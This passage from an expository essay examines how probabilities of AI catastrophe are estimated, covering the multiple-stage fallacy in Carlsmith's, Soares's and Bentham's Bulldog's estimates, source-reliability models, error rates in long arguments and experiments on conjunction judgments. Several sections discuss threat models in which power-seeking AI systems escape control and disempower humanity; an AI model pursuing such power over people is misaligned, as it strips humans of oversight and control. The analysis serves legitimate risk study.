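Yudkowsky's second charge is that people treat every listed stage as necessary even when the outcome can happen without it. Silver's last stage, a fight at the convention, never took place because Trump had already won enough delegates. The Bar-Yams add that a candidate can lose at one stage and still be nominated. Yudkowsky doubts that this error was critical to Silver's estimate, but says he has often seen it elsewhere.

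Carlsmith told Soares that almost any story of catastrophe from power-seeking AI includes his last three premises (great damage, the loss of human power, and the judgment that this loss is a catastrophe). He could imagine exceptions to the earlier premises, such as systems built without strong incentives or a world where safety was easy and people got it wrong anyway, but he didn't think they made up more than half of the risk. If they made up exactly half, his 5% estimate would become about 10%.

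### Shading every stage toward the middle

Yudkowsky's third charge is that people avoid extreme probabilities. Suppose each of six stages truly has a 95% chance of being passed, given that the earlier ones were. The chance of passing all six is 0.95⁶, or 74%. A cautious person who doesn't like to give anything so uncertain more than 80% gets 0.8⁶, or 26%. If she splits the same outcome into twelve stages and still gives each 80%, she gets 7%. Yudkowsky notes that someone who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

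He thinks that people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this mistake. They know that events people call 90% likely often happen less than 90% of the time. Yet the market's 74% for Trump's last two stages requires something like 90% for one and 80% for the other, and many careful people would have thought those figures overconfident.

Shading lowers the product only if the true probabilities are high. If six stages each truly have a 20% chance and the cautious person says 40%, her product is 64 times too high. Some people are also overconfident. If events that a forecaster rates at 95% happen 80% of the time, she should use 80%, and the right product for six stages is 26%. Whether someone is shading or correcting herself depends on how accurate her past forecasts were, and nobody has much of a record on questions such as whether AI will disempower humanity by 2070.

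### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky was harshest about Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, which he called an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy. Cryonics is the freezing of people at death in the hope that future technology can revive them. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), Kaufman explains that some people he asked put the chance at 1 in 2, while another put it below one in a million. Neither side gave him reasons, so he went through the process step by step.

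Kaufman replied that his probabilities were all conditional, though he admitted that his write-up hadn't made this clear enough. In his spreadsheet, *Cryonics Probabilties*, he does state that each figure in his own model assumes everything has gone well so far. He had left out alternative routes on purpose because one path seemed far more likely than any others people had suggested to him. He also disliked the hint that he was a motivated sceptic. Two friends had mostly convinced him that cryonics would work, and he became much more doubtful only after he tried to put numbers on the steps. He wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy.

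This answers the charge of carelessness, but it is harder to know whether he conditioned far enough. The person who reposted Yudkowsky's critique pointed out that Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that freezing a person and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, the reason would probably be something like cryonics having become large and successful, which would also make somebody more likely to develop the technology for revival. Making this sort of adjustment through about 30 probabilities is hard, and labelling them "conditional" doesn't ensure that it has been done.

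However, people who went through the possible problems step by step did not all reach the same tiny answer. Kaufman reports in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates* (2012) that their estimates ranged from 1 in 4 to 1 in 435.

### The case for multiplying

The three errors Yudkowsky describes leave the chain rule itself valid, and anyone who estimates the conclusion directly is still committed to some set of conditional probabilities for the stages. Carlsmith warns in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that compressing an argument into very few premises, or going straight to the conclusion, can conceal how many things have to be true. He adds that a bias in one estimation method doesn't show that another is better.

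He gave Soares a deliberately silly example, a prediction that on New Year's Day you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery. Anyone assessing it should split it into parts and multiply their probabilities. Less obvious cases include detailed forecasts of how a technology will develop over the next five years. Carlsmith thinks that arguments differ in how much they require, and that dividing one into the right parts takes judgment.

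Many forecasters work this way. Asterisk's *How Not To Predict The Future* says that experienced forecasters usually break a complicated question into smaller ones, and niplav (2024) considers the method "unreasonably effective" despite good arguments against it. This partly answers Kaufman's request for examples. But a method that works on questions that resolve within a year or two, where forecasters can learn from their mistakes, may do worse on a chain of unfamiliar events over fifty years.

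The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose a disaster could happen in six independent ways, each with a true probability of 5%. The chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. If a cautious person rounds each 5% up to 20%, she gets 74%. These are the same two figures as in the example of shading, but here the lower one is correct. A longer list of dangers raises her estimate, just as a longer list of requirements lowers it. People rarely do this calculation explicitly. They are more likely to say that there are many ways for things to go wrong, which leaves a strong impression that is harder to check than six numbers.

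### Is AI catastrophe one route or many?

The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* uses Carlsmith and Soares to illustrate two kinds of risk model. In a conjunctive model, every condition on a list must hold for the catastrophe to happen, while in a disjunctive model any one of them is enough.

Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% came mostly from the format. If people try to look reasonably uncertain, they give each premise about 50%. Six premises then give 1.6% and three give 12.5%, and Carlsmith's answer lies between them. Carlsmith had anticipated the worry with a three-premise version, which also came to about 5%, but this is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he deliberately kept his figures consistent across versions. Soares's own quick figures gave 77% with three premises and 69% with six, and he took the small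 drop as a sign that he too was not raising his later probabilities enough.

The effect is small beside the gap between the two men, which is easiest to see in the three-premise version:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build the dangerous kind of system by 2070. | 65% | 85% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive to deploy. | 35% | 95% |
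| Unsafe systems disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe. | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 77% |

Carlsmith and Soares multiplied probabilities for the same three premises. Most of the gap between their results comes from the last two, where Soares's figures are nearly three and nearly five times Carlsmith's. Soares thinks few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, so the world is unlikely to get a useful warning. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and said he had been thinking about revising his fifth premise to link great damage more closely with total loss of control. In this case, splitting up the argument helped show where they disagreed.

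Carlsmith had also reversed his argument to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which came to 95%. Soares replied that this did not check the original estimate. In the reversed version, any one of several things is enough for safety, so moderate probabilities raise the estimate of safety just as they lowered the original estimate of catastrophe. He wanted a list of things that would all have to go right for humanity to survive, and gave three as an illustration: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take safety seriously and are good at it. At probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, these imply a 22.5% chance of survival.

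Carlsmith found this helpful but questioned whether survival really needs all three conditions, since a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If there were a 40% chance of survival when at least one condition failed, the total chance of survival would be 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.4, or about 54%. Yudkowsky's objection about omitted alternative routes can also be made against Soares's list, though here the omitted routes lead to safety.

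In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, Soares (2022) puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds.) For humanity to survive, he argues, the world must allow enough time and caution, researchers must foresee every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and the organisation that builds AGI first must tell real solutions from fake ones without leaking the technology. Soares asks whether he is committing the same fallacy in reverse, and grants that survival is more likely than the product of the separate chances, because a civilisation competent enough to solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. He says that adding items to the list cannot push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks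 this chance is low, and cites the US government's response to COVID-19.

This is a much better argument than a bare list of dangers because it depends on one claim that people can examine. However, a commenter called titotal noticed that Soares takes for granted that an early AI system that turned against humanity would win. If that has only a 50% chance, losing control of AI leads to ruin at most half the time, however many ways it could happen. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) answers part of this by arguing that AI with human-level ability in science and engineering could quickly overtake people in many ways, such as speed or mathematical ability, any one of which would be enough. But a listener may doubt that any mental advantage would translate quickly into power over the physical world. That doubt applies to all of these ways, so adding more of them won't remove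 it.

### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

The dispute came up again over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and arrived at a 2.6% chance of extinction or a similar loss of control from AI with the wrong goals. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, wrote a long rebuttal that sets out the blogger's five stages:

| What might prevent the catastrophe | Chance that it does, if nothing earlier has | Remaining risk |
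|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents. | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training makes them safe enough. | 70% | 27% |
| More sophisticated methods make them safe. | 70% | 8.1% |
| People see a near miss and shut the systems down. | 60% | 3.2% |
| The systems are unable to defeat humanity. | 20% | 2.6% |

The Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. He said he explicitly assumed at each stage that the earlier safeguards had failed, and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. He thought Silver's case was different because if Trump had passed three stages, he would very likely pass the rest, whereas AI systems with bad goals might well still fail to kill everyone.

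Harms accuses him of all three errors. He objects most to the Bulldog's taking "the outside view on each step", which means rating a step from general experience instead of from its details. In Harms's example, someone divides the next hundred years into single years and, knowing little about a year such as 2093, gives humanity a modest-sounding 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each one. The chance of extinction over the whole century is then 63%. The example counts against pessimists as well as optimists, because it shows that someone who knows very little can reach a high estimate of doom by dividing the question into enough steps.

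He also names routes that the five stages leave out. People might use an obedient AI to commit an atrocity, one dangerous system among many safe ones might seize power, or humanity might lose influence gradually through competition. The Bulldog had already given misuse a separate 8%, about three times his 2.6% for AI with the wrong goals. Anyone who quotes the 2.6% as his estimate of the total danger from AI is therefore misreading him.

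The objection about conditioning has some merit against the table. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is probably harder than the Bulldog expected, yet he gives the more sophisticated methods the same 70% chance of working that he gave ordinary training. Lowering that figure to 50%, and the chance of a shutdown from 60% to 40%, would raise the final risk to 6.5%. But even if every safeguard after ordinary training were certain to fail, the risk from these stages could not exceed 27%. To get near the confidence of Yudkowsky and Soares by revising these estimates, he would have to stop believing that ordinary training is likely to make AI safe.

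## When unusual claims count against a source, an argument or one's own checking

Most people who learn that AI might end human control of the world hear it from someone else, and they often don't know how far to trust that person. A surprising claim then gives them reason to revise both their credence in the claim and their trust in the speaker. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) compares the main mathematical models of how to revise both at once. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published the simpler model in 2003.

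### A source that either knows or guesses

Bovens and Hartmann assume that a reliable source always reports the truth and that an unreliable one answers at random, as if by tossing a coin. The listener doesn't know which kind she is dealing with. Let h be her prior for the claim, r her credence that the source is reliable, and a the chance that an unreliable source would assert the claim. After hearing the claim, she should believe that

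P(reliable | report) = hr / [hr + (1 − r)a]

P(claim | report) = h[r + (1 − r)a] / [hr + (1 − r)a].

Suppose the claim starts at 5%, the source has a 70% chance of being reliable, and the coin is fair. The chance that the source is reliable and reports the claim is 0.7 × 0.05, or 0.035. The chance that the source is guessing and reports the claim is 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.15. The total chance of a report is 0.185, so after a report the chance that the source is reliable falls from 70% to 0.035 / 0.185, or 19%. The claim is true whenever a reliable source reports it and in 5% of the cases where a guesser does, so its probability rises from 5% to (0.035 + 0.05 × 0.15) / 0.185, or 23%.

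If the same source goes on to make more claims of this kind, unrelated to the first, the figures change quickly:

| Strange claims so far | Source is reliable | Each claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 5% |
| 1 | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 2% | 7% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 5% |

The second claim lowers the probability of the first from 23% to 7%, although nobody has offered evidence against the first. So a speaker who rests a conclusion on several strange premises, and asks the listener to take them all on trust, makes each premise less believable than it would be on its own.

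This applies only to what the listener takes on the speaker's word. Merdes and colleagues distinguish a doctor who tells a patient that he has a disease from one who tells him that a blood test showed a raised level of a marker for it. In the second case, the patient only has to trust the doctor to report the reading correctly, and can find out elsewhere what the marker means. Carlsmith gives reasons for his premises, so a reader can judge much of his case without deciding how reliable he is.

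The 23% probability for the claim already accounts for the listener's reduced trust in the source. If the listener lowers the source's reliability to 19% and then uses that figure to judge the same claim again, the probability falls to 7%, but this counts the claim's strangeness twice.

In the model, the same speech can also lead two reasonable people to trust the speaker to very different degrees. Someone who is already 80% confident in the claim becomes 96% confident after hearing the same speaker make it, and her trust in him rises from 70% to 79%. The sceptic who started at 5% confidence now trusts him at 19%. Neither has made a mistake, but they will react very differently to whatever he says next. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) notes that the economists Gentzkow and Shapiro used a model of this type to study bias in the news media. If an audience judges a news outlet's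 quality by how plausible its reports sound, the outlet has a reason to leave out true stories that sound implausible.

### Strange claims and merely improbable ones

By the first formula, trust in the source falls if and only if h, the probability that the claim is true, is smaller than a, the probability that an unreliable speaker would make it.

A claim's low probability isn't enough on its own to count against its source. Suppose a newspaper prints last night's winning lottery number, one of a million possibilities. The reader's prior for that number was one in a million, and a careless newspaper that printed a number at random would also have had a one-in-a-million chance of printing it, so h and a are equal. The reader's trust in the newspaper stays at 70%, and she should be about 70% sure of the number.

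The fair coin suits a source who answers a yes-or-no question. But people volunteer many strange claims unprompted, and then a, the chance that an unreliable person would make the claim, could be almost anything. If that chance were only 1%, hearing a claim with a 5% prior probability would raise the probability that it is true to about 92%, compared with 23% under the fair coin. The probability that the speaker is reliable would also rise to about 92%. A listener who hears that a new technology may destroy humanity needs some idea of how often unreliable people say such things. If they say them often, she has good reason to be suspicious. The more unusual and specific the reasoning is, the harder it is to explain as something any alarmist would have come up with.

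Unfamiliarity is different because it depends on what the listener already knows. It is strong evidence that a claim is false if she would probably have heard the claim before had it been true. For example, a doctor might hear of a supposedly common disease that is new to her. If the disease existed, there would be a 95% chance that she already knew of it, so a 50% prior that it exists should fall to about 5%. A lawyer who hears of a supposedly standard step in training AI systems might have had only a 5% chance of already knowing of it if it were real, so her 50% prior should fall only to about 49%.

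By this test, the novelty of an argument about future technology is weak evidence against it, since most people would not have heard the argument whether or not it was sound. Carlsmith's other worry, that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, is a stronger reason for doubt because it rests on how such visions have done in the past. It applies even to listeners who have heard the argument many times.

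### How a plausible detail can help

Adding a claim to a story can't make the whole story more probable if the evidence stays the same. But when a speaker adds a detail, the listener also gets new evidence about the speaker, and in the Bovens–Hartmann model this evidence can raise the story's probability by more than the extra claim lowers it.

Suppose a stranger tells a listener that the town council has secretly bought a castle, which she had thought 5% likely. As before, she starts out 70% confident that the stranger is reliable, and assumes that an unreliable stranger guesses by flipping a fair coin. After the report, she thinks the purchase is 23% likely and the stranger is 19% likely to be reliable. The stranger then adds that the council's leader used to be a teacher, which she already thought 90% likely. A reliable stranger would have had a 90% chance of saying this and a guesser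 only 50%, so her confidence that the stranger is reliable rises to 30%. She now thinks there is a 33% chance that both statements are true, which makes her more confident of the longer story than she was of the shorter one. Her credences are still consistent, because her credence in the castle purchase alone has risen to slightly over 33%. In this example, an added detail makes the longer story more credible than the shorter one was if the detail's prior probability is above about 56%.

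The gain depends on an unreliable speaker being less likely than a reliable one to mention the detail. A swindler would choose details that sound right. If an unreliable speaker were certain to mention the teaching job, hearing about it would give her no reason to trust him more, and the whole story would be 21% likely, a little less than the castle alone was before. The gain also depends on the same person having made both statements. Bovens and Hartmann's *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks* models each item as coming from its own independent source. If a second stranger, just as trustworthy as the first, mentioned the teaching job, the probability of the story would be 0.23 × 0.98, or about 22.5%.

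Independent sources are much more useful when they report the same strange thing. Two strangers who separately say that the council bought a castle raise the probability that it did from 5% to 63%.

### A source that is systematically wrong

In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source can do no worse than guess. The philosopher Erik Olsson and his colleague Staffan Angere also allow for sources that are wrong more often than chance. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, give the example of a wary buyer who hears a used-car dealer say that one car is better than another and takes this as evidence that the first is worse.

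Olsson's listener spreads her trust over every possible level of reliability, from always wrong (0) to always right (1). If M is the average of that spread, a report changes her credence in the claim to

Mh / [Mh + (1 − M)(1 − h)].

A source's report makes a claim more likely if the listener's average estimate of the source's reliability is above 50%, and less likely if it is below 50%. At exactly 50%, the report has no effect. Vallinder and Olsson (2014), in *Trust and the Value of Overconfidence*, show that trust in the source rises whenever the listener already thought the message more than 50% likely, and falls whenever she thought it less than 50% likely.

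Suppose a listener's trust in a source starts at an average of 67%, with higher levels of reliability more likely than lower ones, as in the simulations by Merdes and colleagues. The source makes a series of unrelated claims, and she gives each a 5% probability before hearing it. Hearing the first claim raises its probability to 9.5% and lowers her trust to 52%. Hearing the second raises its probability only to 5.5% and lowers her trust to 42%. Hearing the third lowers its probability to 3.7%. She now treats the source's word as a reason to believe the opposite, whereas a listener in the Bovens–Hartmann model would only ignore it.

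Treating an unreliable source's claim as evidence for the opposite is questionable. A source can be wrong more often than chance only if its claims are somehow connected to the truth, as they are when a liar knows the facts. Ordinary cranks have no such connection. Someone who argues that AI must be safe because the people warning about it are always wrong about technology needs evidence that those people do worse than chance, and a few odd statements aren't enough to show that.

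Merdes and colleagues tested both models in a simulated world. A listener received ten reports from one source about whether a hypothesis was true, and updated her belief and her trust after each. They varied the source's true reliability from 0% to 100% and ran 21,000 simulations at each level. Listeners who kept revising their trust ended up barely more accurate than one who fixed it at 66%. None of them coped with a source that was usually wrong, even though Olsson's model allows for one. A listener who starts out mildly trusting cannot tell a consistent series of lies from a consistent series of truths. When the listener knew in advance how often hypotheses of this type were true, Olsson's model did better against liars. But if such hypotheses were nearly always true or nearly always false, listeners in both models relied so heavily on that expectation that they almost ignored the reports.

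They also give different results depending on how a listener updates. If she updates report by report, carrying forward only her latest figures, her conclusions can depend on the order in which she hears the reports. In the example with strange claims, she would also leave the first at 23% after hearing the second. Reconsidering all the reports together avoids this and gives 7%. But then her final belief depends on the trust she started with, which, unlike her prior for the hypothesis, matters no less as reports accumulate. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither version fully explains how someone should learn whom to trust.

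A listener can judge a source without relying on her own opinions if there is a record of how often it has been right. People trust pregnancy tests because researchers have compared thousands of results with actual pregnancies. Without such a record, the listener has to judge a speaker by her own opinions, which are what she wanted his help with. On AI catastrophe, she can check a speaker's predictions about the next year or two, but not his record at predicting catastrophes.

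### When being convinced is no evidence

A listener can also treat her own sense of conviction as a source whose reliability is in doubt, as Alexander does in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is

odds after = odds before × P(convinced | true) / P(convinced | false).

A reader gives a claim a 5% chance of being true, then finds an argument for it convincing. If arguments for true and false claims each convince her 80% of the time, the probability stays at 5%. If arguments for false claims convince her half as often as arguments for true ones, it rises to 9.5%, and if they convince her a tenth as often, it rises to 34%.

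A reader can estimate the ratio from experience. Alexander got a rough idea of his from rival crackpots who had all convinced him, even though at most one of them could be right. A reader could try the same with AI by studying the best cases for danger and for safety. If she finds each compelling while reading it, her ratio is near one, and finding either case compelling should not change her view much.

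Even a good judge can learn little from a convincing argument if it reached her because it was convincing. Suppose each argument for a true claim has a 20% chance of convincing her, and each argument for a false claim has a 5% chance. If she hears one at random and it convinces her, the likelihood ratio is four, and a claim she thought 5% likely rises to 17%. But if 50 people write arguments for every claim, and others pass on to her any that would convince her, there is a 92% chance that at least one succeeds even when the claim is false. The ratio falls to about 1.08, and the claim rises only to 5.4%. She would learn more from an argument chosen without regard to its persuasiveness, for example by asking a specialist she picked before knowing their opinion.

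A person can keep their prior without siding with the establishment. Alexander accepts the views of professors of archaeology, but he found the crackpots' arguments and the rebuttals to them equally convincing, so he must side with the professors because he trusts them more as sources. One of his commenters, a law student who had researched American eugenics, found that almost everyone involved, up to the Supreme Court, had very convincing arguments for compulsory sterilisation. When the court upheld a sterilisation law in *Buck v. Bell*, the only dissenter was Pierce Butler, who gave no reasons and whom the student considered wrong about everything else. In that case, ignoring the clever arguments led to the right answer, even though it meant disagreeing with prestigious people.

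The reasoning fails when a listener can test the premises without relying on how persuasive they sound. Suppose a public record is 90% likely to contain a certain figure if an argument's conclusion is true and 30% likely if it is false. If the listener gave the conclusion a 5% chance and then finds the figure in the record, she should raise her estimate to about 14%, however gullible she is. Alexander limits his policy to "infamously deceptive arguments in fields I know little about". He says doctors similarly ignore most exciting new studies, many of which are wrong, until repeated trials and reviews have tested the findings. Waiting is sensible partly because other people are doing the testing.

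He also concedes that only people who never learn this helplessness can discover that something basic is wrong. If everyone followed the policy, no one would carefully read a true but unfamiliar argument.

### The chance that the argument is flawed

Even a listener who has checked every premise may have missed a mistake. Ord and colleagues divide the ways a scientific argument can fail into inadequate theories, inadequate models and incorrect calculations. The chance that it is sound is

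P(sound) = P(theory) × P(model | theory) × P(calculation),

where each term is the probability that this part is good enough for the purpose.

They look for rough error rates. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers never are. In hospitals, where a slip can kill, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong. From this Ord and colleagues think it reasonable to assume a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one grows with length as follows:

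| Steps | 1 in 10,000 per step | 1 in 1,000 per step | 1 in 100 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.06% | 0.6% | 6% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 3% | 26% | 95% |

Their example with about 30 steps is a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American particle accelerator. Some people feared it could produce a form of matter that would consume the earth. The analysis put the risk below two in a billion per year. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere in the analysis would be more than a million times larger than that risk estimate.

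The analysis relied on the fact that natural collisions between cosmic rays and other matter had never destroyed the earth or any visible star. After the accelerator had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this reasoning was flawed, because people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the reassuring conclusion still held.

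A flaw just returns the listener to her prior, so fallibility alone can justify only a limited discount. Since

P(X) ≥ P(X | sound) × P(sound),

a reader who accepts that Carlsmith's reasoning would support 5% if it were sound, but ends at 0.1%, must think it at least 98% likely to be unsound. A general sense that long arguments contain mistakes doesn't justify that. If she thinks there is a 26% chance of a serious error, as for 30 steps at 1 in 100 each, the lowest she can go is 3.7%.

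Ord and colleagues note that the same doubt should also temper confident predictions of catastrophe. Suppose someone's argument implies a 99% chance of catastrophe, and he would put the chance at 20% without the argument. If he allows a 10% chance that the argument is seriously flawed, he should lower his estimate to 91%.

They also apply the point to their own paper, since doubting their method doesn't restore full confidence in official risk estimates. Suppose a report puts a risk at one in a billion, and their method would raise it to one in a million. Even if there is a 90% chance that the method is mistaken and the report should be taken at face value, the estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

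However, the discovery of a flaw in an argument can itself be evidence about the conclusion. If many capable people have tried to prove something and every attempt has failed at the same point, a listener might reasonably think the conclusion less likely than she did before hearing the argument.

### Proofs that a machine has checked

Mathematics is an extreme test of whether an argument's length matters, because one bad step can ruin a proof of any size. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the company withdrew three the next day because of a single sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. Three out of 722 is 0.4%,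 a minimum for the error rate, since one day isn't long enough to read them all. The three failures also weren't independent, so multiplying separate chances of error would have been misleading.

Long human proofs have had worse problems. The classification of finite simple groups sorts the basic building blocks of symmetry into families. According to the mathematics magazine Plus, the first full version, announced in 1983, ran to over 10,000 pages in 500 journal articles by more than 100 authors. Closing a gap in it took nine years and another paper of over 1,000 pages. No one person could check the whole proof, so most mathematicians accepted it on trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this dependence on other people's checking a "trust bottleneck".

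A formal proof removes most of the need for trust. Somebody rewrites the argument as code, in steps basic enough for a computer to verify, usually with a program called Lean. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the startup Axiom Math formalised the whole classification in autumn 2026 and found 96 errors in 47 published papers. All were minor and correctable, so the theorem still holds. AI agents at Anthropic had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September, producing 13 million lines of code in 11 days. If each line had even a one-in-a-million chance of containing an undetected error, at least one error would be almost certain, but Lean checks every line, so the length gives no reason to doubt the result.

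Formal verification also helps with doubts that the author cannot pin down. A presentation by Lean (2026) quotes the leading mathematician Peter Scholze, who had "some small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs, much like a listener who can't say which premise of an argument is false. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof in Lean without fully understanding it, and it needed only minor corrections.

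Some doubt remains, mostly for reasons unrelated to length. The checker can be faulty. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a bug in Lean that let through a tiny bogus proof of the theorem. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug, which affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. A formal proof can also depend on axioms that its author has added. Rute (2025), writing in a forum for Lean users, lists these among the things amateurs need advice about. And the code may not match the mathematics it is meant to express. Quanta Magazine reports that Meta's attempt to formalise 26 textbooks was full of errors. A reader can examine the checker, the axioms and the statement of the theorem without reading the millions of lines of proof.

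### What comes closest for empirical arguments

Proof checking establishes that a conclusion follows from its premises. This removes most of the doubt about a mathematical proof, because people have usually agreed on the axioms already, but it hardly helps with an argument about the future, where most of the doubt is about the premises. A machine could check Carlsmith's argument in a few lines, for example, but that wouldn't show whether figures such as 40% are right, which is the doubtful part.

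Checking every step of an argument also can't reveal what the argument leaves out. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the earth's heat to calculate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age. Ord and colleagues explain that he didn't allow for heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered. His estimate would have been wrong even if his arithmetic was perfect. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model neglected the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7.

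As remedies, Ord and colleagues suggest testing a model of rare disasters on smaller and more common ones, having different people repeat the calculations, looking for separate theories that give the same answer, and setting a team of critics against the team that made the estimate. They praise the safety case for the Large Hadron Collider, the accelerator near Geneva, for giving several arguments against the fear that it might create a dangerous black hole. Physicists argued first that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. If it didn't, it should also be unable to lose its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced charged black holes that got trapped in the earth, which has survived. If both arguments failed, any black hole able to consume the earth quickly would also have destroyed very dense stars long ago, and those stars still exist. Each argument covers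 cases where the earlier ones fail, so adding arguments makes the conclusion more secure.

The last of those arguments depends on the same kind of event having already happened many times in nature. We know of no long series of earlier civilisations that built AI systems more capable than themselves. People can test whether present systems seek power in ways nobody intended, and critics can challenge the reasoning about later ones. These tests should affect a listener's confidence in particular premises, but they provide less direct evidence about the fifth, that the damage would grow until humanity had permanently lost power.

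## Experiments on how people estimate combined probabilities

Experiments suggest that people usually overestimate the chance that several things are all true when they judge it as a whole, without calculating. Underestimating that chance is therefore unlikely to explain why long arguments persuade so few people.

### Gambles and spinners

In Bar-Hillel's *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. In one choice, they could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time. Most preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was 48% (0.9⁷), compared with 50% for the single draw. Most also preferred the single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws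 from a bag that was 10% red, which had a 52% chance of winning. Bar-Hillel's explanation was that people's estimates stay too close to the probability of one draw, so they overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

These gambles differed by only two percentage points, but people's errors can be much larger. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, showed people sets of three spinners, each partly black, and asked for the chance that all three arrows would stop on black. When half of each spinner was black, the right answer was 12.5% and the average answer was 34%. When an eighth of each was black, the right answer was 0.2% and the average was 8%, about forty times too high. Across the twelve sets, 78% of participants at least once rated black on all three spinners as more likely than black on the least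 likely spinner alone.

People gave similar answers whether the spinners stood for a lottery or for a leak of toxic waste, in which the chemicals had to escape, reach someone and make that person ill. Their answers also changed little when the victim was themselves rather than a stranger, so wishful thinking doesn't seem to explain the error. They also underestimated the chance of at least one success. For twelve single spinners, their own estimates implied a 99.6% chance that at least one would stop on black, but they put it at 67%.

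Fischhoff also describes an earlier experiment by the psychologist Paul Slovic, in which people were much keener to play a gamble that needed four likely events than one that needed a single event, although the chance of winning was the same. Four events at 80% each, for instance, have the same combined chance as one at 41%.

### The conjunction fallacy

People commit the conjunction fallacy when they rate a conjunction as more probable than one of its parts. This is a more obvious mistake than rating it below each part but still too high. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated the fallacy with a description of Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller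 who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

The rate varied a great deal with the wording and the participants:

| Problem | Participants | Share committing the fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: choose the more probable statement | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Linda: the short statement adds "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
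| Linda: choose which statement to bet on | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
| Linda: rate each statement from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students who had taken statistics | 36% |
| Rank a patient's likely symptoms | 103 physicians | 91% on average |
| A man has had a heart attack, or has had one and is over 55 | 115 undergraduates | 58% |
| A man has had a heart attack, or has had one and a different man is over 55 | 90 undergraduates | 29% |

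Some participants may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. The "whether or not" version makes that reading implausible, and fewer people made the mistake with it, but most still did. A similar misreading is less likely to explain the physicians' answers. Their instructions said that a patient could have several of the symptoms, and 60 of the 62 who answered a question about this confirmed that they had understood it.

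Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence turned up in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which can appear only if the shorter one does. Among people playing for real money, 65% chose the longer sequence, presumably because it had a more typical share of greens. A plausible detail can also be a reason to trust a speaker more, as in the Bovens–Hartmann model, but that can't explain this result because no speaker was reporting the rolls.

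Answers to the heart-attack problem suggest that people make more errors when the statements are connected. Age makes a heart attack easier to explain, and the error rate halved when the age belonged to someone else. Causes have a similar effect on forecasts. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, mostly professional analysts, about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events.

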